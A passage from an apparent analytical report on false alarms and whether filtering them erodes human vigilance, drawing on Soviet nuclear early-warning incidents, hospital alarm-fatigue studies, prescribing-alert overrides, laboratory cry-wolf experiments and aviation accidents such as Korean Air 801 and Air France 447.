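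Even if Soviet commanders had believed the alarm, they could not have launched immediately. The duty officer would first have contacted the country's leaders over a secure network, in a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they could have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command. Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, and this command made it possible to send them one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Only after that could the leaders have ordered a launch, and they could still have chosen not to respond. Sunlight on clouds had caused the alarm, so no explosions would have followed, and on this account the process would have stopped regardless of what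 Petrov reported.

Soviet planners accepted this delay for practical reasons. A review in the late 1960s had recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars gave too little warning for a faster response. The planners also did not need many weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

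Podvig also describes two earlier incidents. On 13 January 1978, a commander showing his radar site to a senior party official ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated attack from China appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Petrov had thought that career soldiers would follow the machine's instructions, but at nearly all of these centres they did not.

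Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have waited for explosions. The BBC states that protocol called for retaliation. Podvig himself once put more weight on launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. In *The operational status of the Russian space-based early warning system* (1994), he called it an important building block of both countries' deterrence, and he still accepts that the Soviet system was technically capable of it. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation. That is a weaker safeguard than waiting for explosions, since it allows a launch based on sensors alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes the more recent Russian procedure similarly. Either requirement would have ruled out a launch on the 1983 alarm alone,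 because clouds over Montana could not have shown up as incoming warheads on a Soviet radar.

A more serious reply to Podvig concerns the preliminary command, which he treats as the worst plausible outcome but does not find very alarming. The command would have removed a physical barrier to launch and given a reserve command post the authority to order one if that post detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. His account of how cautiously the system worked also relies heavily on an interview with one Soviet official and a book by a retired colonel. Chatham House credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which is a more modest claim than that he saved the world and is easier to defend.

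### The rocket off Norway

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry notified neighbouring countries, including Russia, that scientists would launch a research rocket from the island of Andøya between 15 January and 10 February. The letter gave the launch site and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall, but this information never reached the Russian radar crews. Chatham House records two explanations: a mistake at the Russian foreign ministry and a letter lost in the mail. A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow to notify each other of ballistic missile launches did not cover scientific rockets.

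Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962. The 1995 rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much bigger than the earlier ones and roughly the size of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). Its stages also dropped away as a Trident's would. On 25 January it climbed to about 1,500 km, in view of the radar at Olenegorsk in Russia's far north-west. PBS reports that to the technicians it looked like a Trident that might explode a warhead high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars. Petrov's best argument, that a few missiles are a strange way to start a nuclear war, would not have helped here, because a single missile could plausibly be used to blind the other side before an attack.

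The crew alerted Moscow to a possible missile. Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system quoted by the museum, explained that the duty officers had no time to ask for advice and did not want to become scapegoats. They followed their instructions, as they had in dozens of drills, which was the right thing to do given what they knew. Any doubt about the alarm came from someone higher up.

The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* describes this case, the Cheget, as holding launch codes for ordering a strike. Podvig describes it as a terminal through which the leaders can send the preliminary command once they have agreed on a response. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces quoted by Chatham House,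 called the idea of a presidential "nuclear button" erroneous because no missile can launch without the crews at the military command posts. Yeltsin said he used the case to contact his commanders and follow the rocket's path.

Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the nuclear briefcase that day. No disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated it to him the day after. Other official information about the launch was unreliable. The news agency Interfax, citing a defence ministry source, reported that Russia had shot the missile down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

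If Yeltsin did look at the display, it should have reassured him. Russia's satellites still covered the American missile fields round the clock, and Geoffrey Forden argued, for PBS and in a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, that they showed no mass attack on its way. Podvig agrees about the coverage in his history of the system, but he adds that the Oko satellites could not detect launches from submarines, which the radar seemed to have found. Russia had a few newer satellites that could cover parts of the Atlantic, but they were still largely experimental. The satellites could therefore rule out a main attack from American silos, but they could not identify the rocket. The radar track was more useful because it led away from Russia. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

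Accounts of the danger vary widely. Smithsonian magazine reports that Russian submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for a nuclear response. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) states that Russia's strategic forces were on high alert under launch-on-warning procedures, and that one of Yeltsin's commanders reportedly mistook the falling stages for extra warheads. On the PBS page, Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack, but also that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert", but not a full strategic one. Podvig adds that no account describes the leaders issuing even a preliminary command.

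The milder version has better support. The alarming version relies heavily on Yeltsin's announcement and treats opening the case as the last step before a launch. Arms Control Wonk's *It's broken, so don't fix it* (2005) notes that the episode helped build support for improving Russia's warning system, which may have encouraged people to present the episode as a close call.

### Doubt and the alarms we remember

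The first premise of the erosion argument is that doubt and checking stopped past false alarms. This is true of 1983, although other safeguards would probably have stopped the alarm without Petrov. It fits 1995 less well, because the radar crew passed the alarm on and, by Yeltsin's account, the leaders mainly watched the rocket until its flight ended.

According to the second premise, this doubt rested on experience of false alarms and on independent evidence. The American officers had excellent independent evidence but little experience of computer faults. Petrov had experience of faults but little independent evidence. Podvig thinks this was common on the Soviet side, where operators knew their systems were unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly. In 1995 the rocket was bigger than any the crews had seen from that site, and the letter that would have explained it had gone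 astray. Experience and independent evidence therefore look more like substitutes than joint requirements. If so, a filter that reduces people's experience of false alarms does less harm where they can still check alerts independently.

A dispute about repairing Russia's satellites concerned much the same point. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, a paper from Stanford's research centre CISAC, appeared when Russia had only three working warning satellites. It argued that the decay made the system less dangerous because people would be less likely to act on an alarm they could not trust, and that repairs would raise their confidence. Forden wanted the satellites repaired so that they could reassure leaders when another sensor raised an alarm. Distrust also makes people slower to believe a real warning, which a working second sensor does not. A country that plans to wait for explosions before responding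 can accept that delay, but most people who handle alerts cannot.

These cases are a skewed sample. An alarm becomes famous when someone dismisses it and turns out to be right. Few people have heard of the 1978 alarm, which had no hero, and alarms that staff dismissed without a thought are rarely recorded. Mistakes that nobody caught are usually remembered as something other than false alarms. For example, three and a half weeks before Petrov's shift, Soviet forces mistook a Korean airliner for a spy plane and shot it down with 269 people on board.

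The nuclear record includes no real missile attack, so nobody can measure how often officers would recognize one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. To tell skepticism from indifference, we have to rely on accounts of what people did before they knew the alarm was false, and in Petrov's case most of those accounts come from Petrov himself.

The harmless endings are also weak evidence that the risk was low. Podvig's history adds an alarm in March 1979, when a Soviet system processed as real the trajectory of an American missile used for calibration. With the alarms of January 1978, November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, 1983 and 1995, there were seven. If each had carried a 35% chance of ending in a nuclear launch, all seven would still have ended harmlessly about one time in 20, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05. The real risk was surely far lower, but we know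 that from the safeguards, not the outcomes. None of the seven came at the height of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, when, as the research organisation RAND notes, leaders may be more inclined to launch on an apparently credible warning.

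## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Unlike nuclear warning crews, hospital nurses hear a few real emergencies among the false alarms that their monitors sound all day, and researchers have filmed how they respond. Hospitals are therefore a good place to test the erosion argument's second premise, that people's doubt rested on experience of false alarms and on independent evidence. If experience alone produces careful doubt, nurses who hear the most useless alarms should still pick out the emergencies. If it produces alarm fatigue, they should respond more slowly or weakly to all alarms, the neglect that Harold Brown feared in 1980.

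### How many alarms there are, and how few matter

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued the alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* in 2013. Hospitals had told the commission of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. The alert also describes a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury, whose monitor gave alarms for a racing heart and falling oxygen. Staff came after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

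The Joint Commission called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gave no count for it. It did count events involving alarms wrongly turned off (36), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that staff could not hear everywhere (25) and bad settings (21). Fatigue may explain many of the alarms that people turned off, but not those that staff could not hear. Reporting was voluntary, so the figures do not measure how often such deaths occur.

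For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Only 381,560 made a sound, about 187 per bed per day, and the rest appeared as text on a screen, so the monitors were already doing crude triage. Harmless activity such as brushing one's teeth can set off the alarm for a stopped heart, and when nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recordings, they found that 88.8% were false.

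Newer counts are similar. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports 122 alarms per bed per day in ordinary units in Berlin during the winter of 2020–21, and 151 in the COVID units. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months of 2023. The two larger departments had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour. About 85% of the alarms were technical, typically caused by a loose or faulty sensor. These studies count different things, so they cannot show whether the problem is growing.

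Hospital researchers usually count "non-actionable" alarms, meaning those that call for no treatment or consultation. Many of these are true. Of the 168 alarms for a dangerous fast rhythm that Drew and colleagues confirmed as real, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. A nurse who ignores such an alarm may believe the monitor but think that nothing needs doing, whereas the officers at NORAD doubted that their warning was true. The hospital evidence therefore bears most directly on whether people keep checking alarms, and only indirectly on whether they disbelieve them.

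### Filming the response

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, placed up to six small cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital. They filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses over 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers judged every alarm from the footage and found that 12.9% of alarms for a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, compared with 1.0% on the ward.

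The team studied potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was with the patient, and timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They compared this delay with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until nurses had answered half of alarms | Intensive care: three-quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three-quarters |
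|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, nurses slowed down across the board. On the ward, they answered half the alarms about as fast as before, even for the patients with the most alarms, but left a quarter of them for nearly an hour or longer. That looks more like prioritizing some alarms than becoming less responsive to all of them, although the bottom row covers only 58 ward alarms and 27 in intensive care. The study was also too small to adjust for workload, and the nurse of a patient whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be busy for other reasons. Alarm fatigue is a plausible explanation for the delays but not the only one.

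The hospital then ran a larger study, which Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* summarises. Researchers filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, but only about 0.5% were actionable. Nurses responded to those in about a minute, while accounts put the typical delay for all alarms at either seven or ten minutes. Christopher Bonafide, who led both studies, told HealthDay that the nurses' intuition about which alarms mattered "was correct".

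This is the best evidence that people who hear many useless alarms can still tell which ones matter, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because it comes from about 50 alarms. The 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable mainly if it led to treatment or a consultation. If the later study did the same, a quick response made an alarm more likely to be classed as actionable, because a child whose oxygen level recovers before anyone arrives needs no treatment. Reviewers could also count alarms that staff should have acted on but did not, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

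Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Years of alarms may have made experienced nurses less attentive, or taught them which alarms could wait. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the two groups on actionable alarms alone, and the 50 actionable alarms are too few. Responses also slowed with each hour of a shift, which either ordinary tiredness or alarm fatigue could explain.

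In the Swedish emergency departments, staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. Johansson and colleagues estimated that staff took one second longer to confirm a severe alarm for every 128 additional alarms per hour, and one second longer to confirm a less severe one for about every five. An increase of 250 alarms an hour, roughly the difference between early morning and afternoon, would add about two seconds for a severe alarm and 52 seconds for a less severe one. Staff prioritized the most severe alarms, but the monitor had assigned the severity levels and gave each a different sound, so this is evidence that people can use a good ranking, not that they had learned to judge alarms themselves. Staff could also confirm an alarm by pressing a button, without examining the patient.

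Some nurses admit to doing that. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there several days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another described a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so she noticed too late to prevent a poor recovery. In the terms used earlier, this is indifference rather than skepticism, because nobody checked.

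### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient, prescribing software shows a warning that the doctor can accept or override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, so a high override rate alone is weak evidence of whether doctors are being careful.

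In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts and found that doctors had overridden 53% of them. Doctors dismissed 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about kidney function. Yet reviewers thought 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. If the reviewers were right, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. Doctors who could tell good warnings from bad would not have dismissed both kinds equally often, so these doctors seem to have applied one high threshold to every alert.

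Doctors in intensive care did better. In 2018 Wong and colleagues judged 82% of 2,448 overrides there to be appropriate. But harm or potential harm from a drug followed about 16 in every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with fewer than three in every 100 appropriate ones.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. He warned volunteers that they would get an electric shock, cancelled the threat and then warned them again. The second warning frightened them less. He called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect, now better known as the cry-wolf effect. But Breznitz measured fear, and a person who is less frightened by a warning can still check it.

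In a later experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). Most students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of alarms when about a quarter were true.

Matching feels like a sensible compromise but is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell the alarms apart. If a share *p* of alarms is true and she answers that same share at random, the share of decisions she gets right is

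$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When 25% of alarms are true, people who match that rate by answering a random 25% of alarms are right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. Matching also leaves a random three-quarters of the real alarms unanswered. Manzey and colleagues found that some apparent matching comes from averaging people who ignore nearly every alarm with people who answer many. Those who answered only some alarms mostly answered a larger share than were true. When 10% of alarms were true, for example, they responded to 20%, perhaps because they were reluctant to ignore an alarm altogether.

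Missing a real emergency and making a wasted trip do different amounts of harm. A nurse should answer an alarm when *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the alarm is actionable, *L* is the harm that answering a real alarm would prevent, and *C* is the harm of going to look, such as delayed care for other patients. With 1% of alarms actionable, as on the Philadelphia ward, answering is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is more than 100 times as bad as a wasted trip. A stopped heart clearly meets that threshold, but a brief dip in oxygen may not when three other patients need the nurse. Some of what hospitals call alarm fatigue is probably nurses making this calculation roughly and under pressure.

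False alarms can also damage attention when no alarm is sounding. Meyer's distinction suggests that compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence are separate. If so, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

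Misses reduced only reliance, as the theory predicted. Students whose alarm missed most failures watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it missed. When the alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect alarm. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, and they tracked the target worse even before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people lose trust in the whole system.

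The most important result for the second premise is that students with frequent false alarms were worse at telling real failures from safe trials than students with no alarm at all, with *d′* scores of 2.04 and 3.03 respectively. The students with false alarms did check them, since they rejected about two-thirds, and the screen told them after every trial whether they had been right. But doubting so many alarms used up attention they needed for the gauge.

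### The case for filtering

These findings make a good case for filters. If useless alarms slow people down and take up their attention, removing the alarms should give some of it back. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and others in which people responded promptly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowed markedly at 25%. An expert named Fairbanks made a similar point about ventilators to Relias Media: staff go to those alarms because they are rarely false. (He also called them shrill, which must help.)

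A filter on an ordinary ward would have to discard more than 98% of the non-actionable alarms, and keep every actionable one, to raise the actionable share from 1% to 39%. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier projects that cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50% through adjusted thresholds and better skin preparation under the electrodes. Halving the non-actionable alarms would raise the actionable share to only about 2%. Nurses would still spend less time on alarms, which may matter more than the change in the actionable share.

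The two methods in those projects also work differently. Better skin preparation gives the monitor a cleaner signal, so it can reduce false alarms without causing misses. Using every available heart lead, as Drew and colleagues recommend, can do the same. A wider alarm limit only moves the threshold, so it can also silence real alarms. A delay falls between the two, because trivial problems often correct themselves before it ends. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but every baby in real trouble would have waited 30 seconds longer for help. AI filters are meant to improve on such simple rules, and their results in use are covered later in this report.

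Success in hospitals would not show that filtering alarms is equally safe elsewhere, because hospital staff can often look at the patient. A nurse who doubts an alarm can see whether the child is pink and breathing without relying on the monitor. In the 2015 study, a clinician was already in the room for about 44% of potentially critical alarms. Nurses also visit for other reasons, so they may notice an emergency that a filter has hidden. A security analyst may have no other reason to look at a computer once software closes its alert, and a missile officer cannot check a warning by looking at the supposed target.

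However, nurses in the same study were out of the room for the other 56% of those alarms, and on the ward their median time to look in was 9.8 minutes. A filter that saves them some time could therefore lead them to check patients more, even though they would see fewer false alarms.

### When exposure teaches

False alarms improve people's judgment only if people find out which alarms were false and what distinguished them. A nurse who goes to the bedside learns within seconds whether the alarm was false. After enough visits she may know that one child's sensor slips whenever he kicks and that another child does stop breathing. The Philadelphia nurses responded faster to a patient whose alarms they had answered before, which would fit this kind of learning. The American missile officers could get similar feedback on sensor reports by comparing them with a second kind of sensor.

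A nurse who silences an alarm from the doorway doesn't learn whether it mattered. If it was false, or true but trivial, nothing happens and she feels justified. If it was an early sign of trouble, the consequence may come hours later, on a colleague's shift. Similarly, a doctor who overrides a kidney warning may never see the damage. Because nearly every ignored alert seems to have been safe to ignore, clinicians need more evidence before they respond to the next one, but they get no better at telling which alerts matter.

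Which of these happens depends on how much time people have. In the chemical-plant experiments, some students went back to ignoring alarms they could have checked when they were given an extra task. Dixon's students had feedback and raw data, but the gauge was hard to read and the target kept drifting. So feedback and independent evidence are not enough for people who are too busy to use them.

The second premise is therefore only partly right. Independent evidence and time to consult it help staff question alarms carefully, but false alarms alone are at least as likely to make staff neglect them. Staff lose little useful experience when a filter removes alarms nobody was checking, but they lose more when it removes alarms they used to investigate and learn from. A hospital that counts only how many alarms it has silenced cannot tell which kind it has removed.

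## False and suppressed warnings in aviation

Aviation investigators can often work out what a silenced warning would have done, while hospitals seldom can. Flight recorders and radar preserve the data, so investigators can replay a crash with the missing warning switched back on. Older aviation warnings also follow simple written rules, so investigators can identify the rule that stopped a warning and the reason for it. In two crashes, at Guam in 1997 and over the Atlantic in 2009, designers had silenced a warning in certain conditions to prevent false alarms.

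### Ground-proximity warnings

In 1974 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are about to fly a working plane into the ground. The original version uses radio to measure the plane's height above the terrain directly below, and combines this with the plane's speed, descent rate and landing configuration. It can't detect terrain ahead, so its warning comes too late if the ground rises steeply. It can also go off when a plane on a normal approach passes over a harmless ridge. This is a nuisance alert, meaning that the system has followed its rules but the crew doesn't need to do anything. Nuisance alerts made pilots trust the early systems much less.

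The enhanced version, which the FAA certified in 1997, compares the plane's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles, so it can warn of a mountain still some distance ahead. This better evidence helps it tell real threats from false ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes two government studies that compared the systems. In the first, researchers modelled 44 crashes of small turbine planes that had no ground-proximity warning and concluded that the original system could have prevented 33 and the enhanced one 42. In the second, they examined nine airline crashes and judged that the original system should have prevented four and the enhanced one all nine. These figures assume that crews obey the warnings. In two of the nine crashes, the original system had sounded, but poorly coordinated crews had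 failed to pull up decisively.

Nuisance alerts continued after warning systems gained terrain maps. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority found seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one in flight data and incident reports for the year to March 2006, according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that many unwanted alerts came from software that airlines had failed to update, and that many airlines had never updated the terrain database.

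The authority worried that so many false warnings would make pilots slower to respond, and earlier research had found that pilots often delay. But the warnings are rare. FlightGlobal reports that the authority estimates about 26 per million flights and the manufacturer, Honeywell, up to 60. A pilot who flies 500 times a year would get one about every 77 years at the first rate and every 33 at the second. Few pilots in those fleets can have learned to distrust the warnings from repeated false alarms, as a nurse might. Those who delayed may have distrusted the system because of its reputation, or the warning may simply have surprised them.

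NBAA, the American business aviation association, quotes the head of its working group on these accidents as saying that response rates are "generally quite poor" in cloud or clear air, by night or day, and over mountains or flat land. If pilots were holding back because they could see that the terrain was clear, they should respond better when they can't see it. They apparently don't, which suggests that many are not checking.

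### Guam, 1997

Controllers have a separate warning system on the ground. Radar computers compare the altitude each plane transmits with a map of safe altitudes and alert a controller if the plane is too low. The controller must then warn the crew by radio. The Guam system originally covered the area within 55 nautical miles of the airport radar. Controllers thought too many of its alerts were false, so in 1993 staff prepared a change to its settings.

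Under the new rule, the system raised no alert for a plane within 54 miles of the radar, however low the plane was. It still compared the plane's altitude with the map between 54 and 55 miles, but this remaining ring had less than 4% of the original area and lay almost entirely over the sea, where there was hardly any high ground to hit. FlightGlobal at first reported a software error, but an official chronology, *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), calls the change intentional and "neither a fluke nor a malfunction".

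The change, which FAA representatives described as a temporary solution, took effect in February 1995. FAA inspectors noted it that July, but only as an "informational" item that required no action. New software arrived in 1996 with the same restriction, and the inspectors' next report, in April 1997, did not mention the restriction. When investigators asked the reason for the change, the FAA could not produce documents that explained it.

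On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 was approaching Guam at night in rain. The radio beam that normally guides planes down at the correct angle was out of service, so the captain had to descend in steps, levelling off at set altitudes. He descended too early and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. Engineers later replayed the flight using the controllers' alert system with its original settings and found that the alert would have sounded 64 seconds before impact.

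The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds would have been enough, although the approach controller would have had to pass the alert to the tower controller, who would then have had to warn the crew. The approach controller had stopped watching the flight when he handed it over. He did not notice a visual warning on a second radar display, which used a cruder rule and showed the warning from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it. The suppressed alert would also have made a sound, so he would have been more likely to notice it. It would probably have saved the plane, but that is less certain than the 64 seconds suggest.

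The investigators mainly blamed the crew, naming as the probable cause the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two officers' failure to monitor and challenge him. The captain was tired, and the airline had trained its crews on too few kinds of approach. Although a filter withheld one warning, the cockpit's own ground-proximity system was working. It announced that the plane had reached the minimum height 12 seconds before impact, when a climb would probably still have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. When it then warned "sink rate", meaning that the plane was descending too fast, the crew dismissed the warning, answering "sink rate okay". The first officer called for the captain to abandon the landing six seconds before impact.

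Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the full system with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the filter had prevented roughly 16,000 over its two and a half years. If each had taken ten seconds to dismiss, the filter saved controllers about 45 hours of attention but removed a good chance of saving 228 lives. The filter made certain that controllers would never hear the real alarm, though with 18 nuisance alarms a day they might have learned to ignore it. Adjusting the settings was a third option, which the FAA tried only after the crash.

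The Guam case also shows a weakness in the earlier arithmetic for a triage filter, which assumed that the filter would lose one real alert in ten. That average treats misses as if they were spread evenly, but the Guam filter lost every alert near the airport, where planes fly low. To judge a filter, people need to know which real events it misses as well as how many.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

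The final report of France's accident investigators, the BEA, explains how the stall warning worked once the plane had lost its automatic protection against stalling:

1. Sensors measured the angle at which the air met the plane.
2. If the highest valid reading passed a limit, a voice called "stall" and an alarm sounded.
3. If all three airspeed readings fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid.
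4. Without a valid angle, the warning stayed silent.

The third step was meant to prevent spurious warnings, since the angle sensors need enough moving air to work. A plane moving that slowly is normally on the ground. But this plane was falling with its nose up, and the air was reaching it from about 40 degrees below, which makes forward-facing probes read too low. At the last recorded moment it was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at about 108, for a total speed of roughly 150 knots, ignoring wind. The filter treated a low speed reading as a sign that the angle sensors could not be trusted. A deep stall can also produce a low reading, so the rule was most likely to silence the warning when the stall was at its worst.

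It also made the warning misleading. According to a BEA note from May 2011, when the co-pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again and the alarm restarted. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. It is unclear whether either co-pilot reasoned this way. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit as the warning was becoming intermittent, and its starts and stops "certainly contributed" to his confusion, according to the final report.

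But the filter did not cause the stall, and the crew had already had a clear warning. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the alarm had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. By the time it became intermittent, the plane was so deep in the stall that the BEA thought only an exceptionally purposeful crew might have recovered it.

The BEA gives several reasons why the pilots may have doubted the stall warning, which was correct. It had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it less credible. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the plane, indicated that the pilot flying should keep the nose up. He seems to have feared that the plane was flying too fast, and he may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises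 where they expected the warning. Crews in earlier incidents with blocked probes had often doubted the warning too.

This case is difficult for people who admire the doubters of 1979 and 1983, because these pilots also disbelieved a machine and the alarm was right. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack, which had triggered the alarm, so they could not check it directly. They could have inferred the stall from the nose-up attitude, the vibration and the rapid loss of height, but neither had the knowledge of high-altitude flight or the calm to do so. One of the automated cues also contradicted the alarm. Flying reports that the BEA recommended better training and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

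### Controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers get far more false alerts than airline pilots do. Their radar software raises a conflict alert when it predicts two planes will come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en route control centres were nuisances.

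*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested whether controllers respond worse where more alerts are false, as they should if false alarms alone produced neglect. The researchers used radar records of 497 alerts to work out whether each was true, whether a plane then changed course, how long that took and whether the planes came closer than the rules allow. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. The study found no sign of this cry-wolf effect. Centres with more false alerts had no more ignored or delayed responses to true ones, and no more planes too close together.

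The most likely reason is that controllers watch the planes on radar and predict conflicts themselves. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. A false alert does little harm when the controller already knows why the two planes will miss each other, as she usually does. In the terms of the erosion argument, she has independent evidence about the software's prediction, though she and the software rely on the same radar.

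If controllers act before the alert, the study also can't distinguish those who trust alerts from those who have stopped listening to them. The result is therefore good evidence that false alerts did no harm there, but weaker evidence that controllers still trusted the alerts. In addition, 53% of these alerts were true, more than the 39% at which people still responded promptly in the experiment by Getty and others. The West African centre in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) would be a much harder test, because experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts there to be false.

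Students did behave differently in the laboratory. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a flight-like tracking task while an alert helped them watch for other planes. As more alerts became false, the students complied less and tracked better, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention. Watching traffic competed with the students' main task, which was not the case for the controllers.

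### The Washington collision of 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. According to the investigators' analysis, which Homendy (2026) presented to the Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, a true conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. Less than two seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. They said they did, and he let them continue to keep clear of it by sight. The crew missed part of his instruction because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds.

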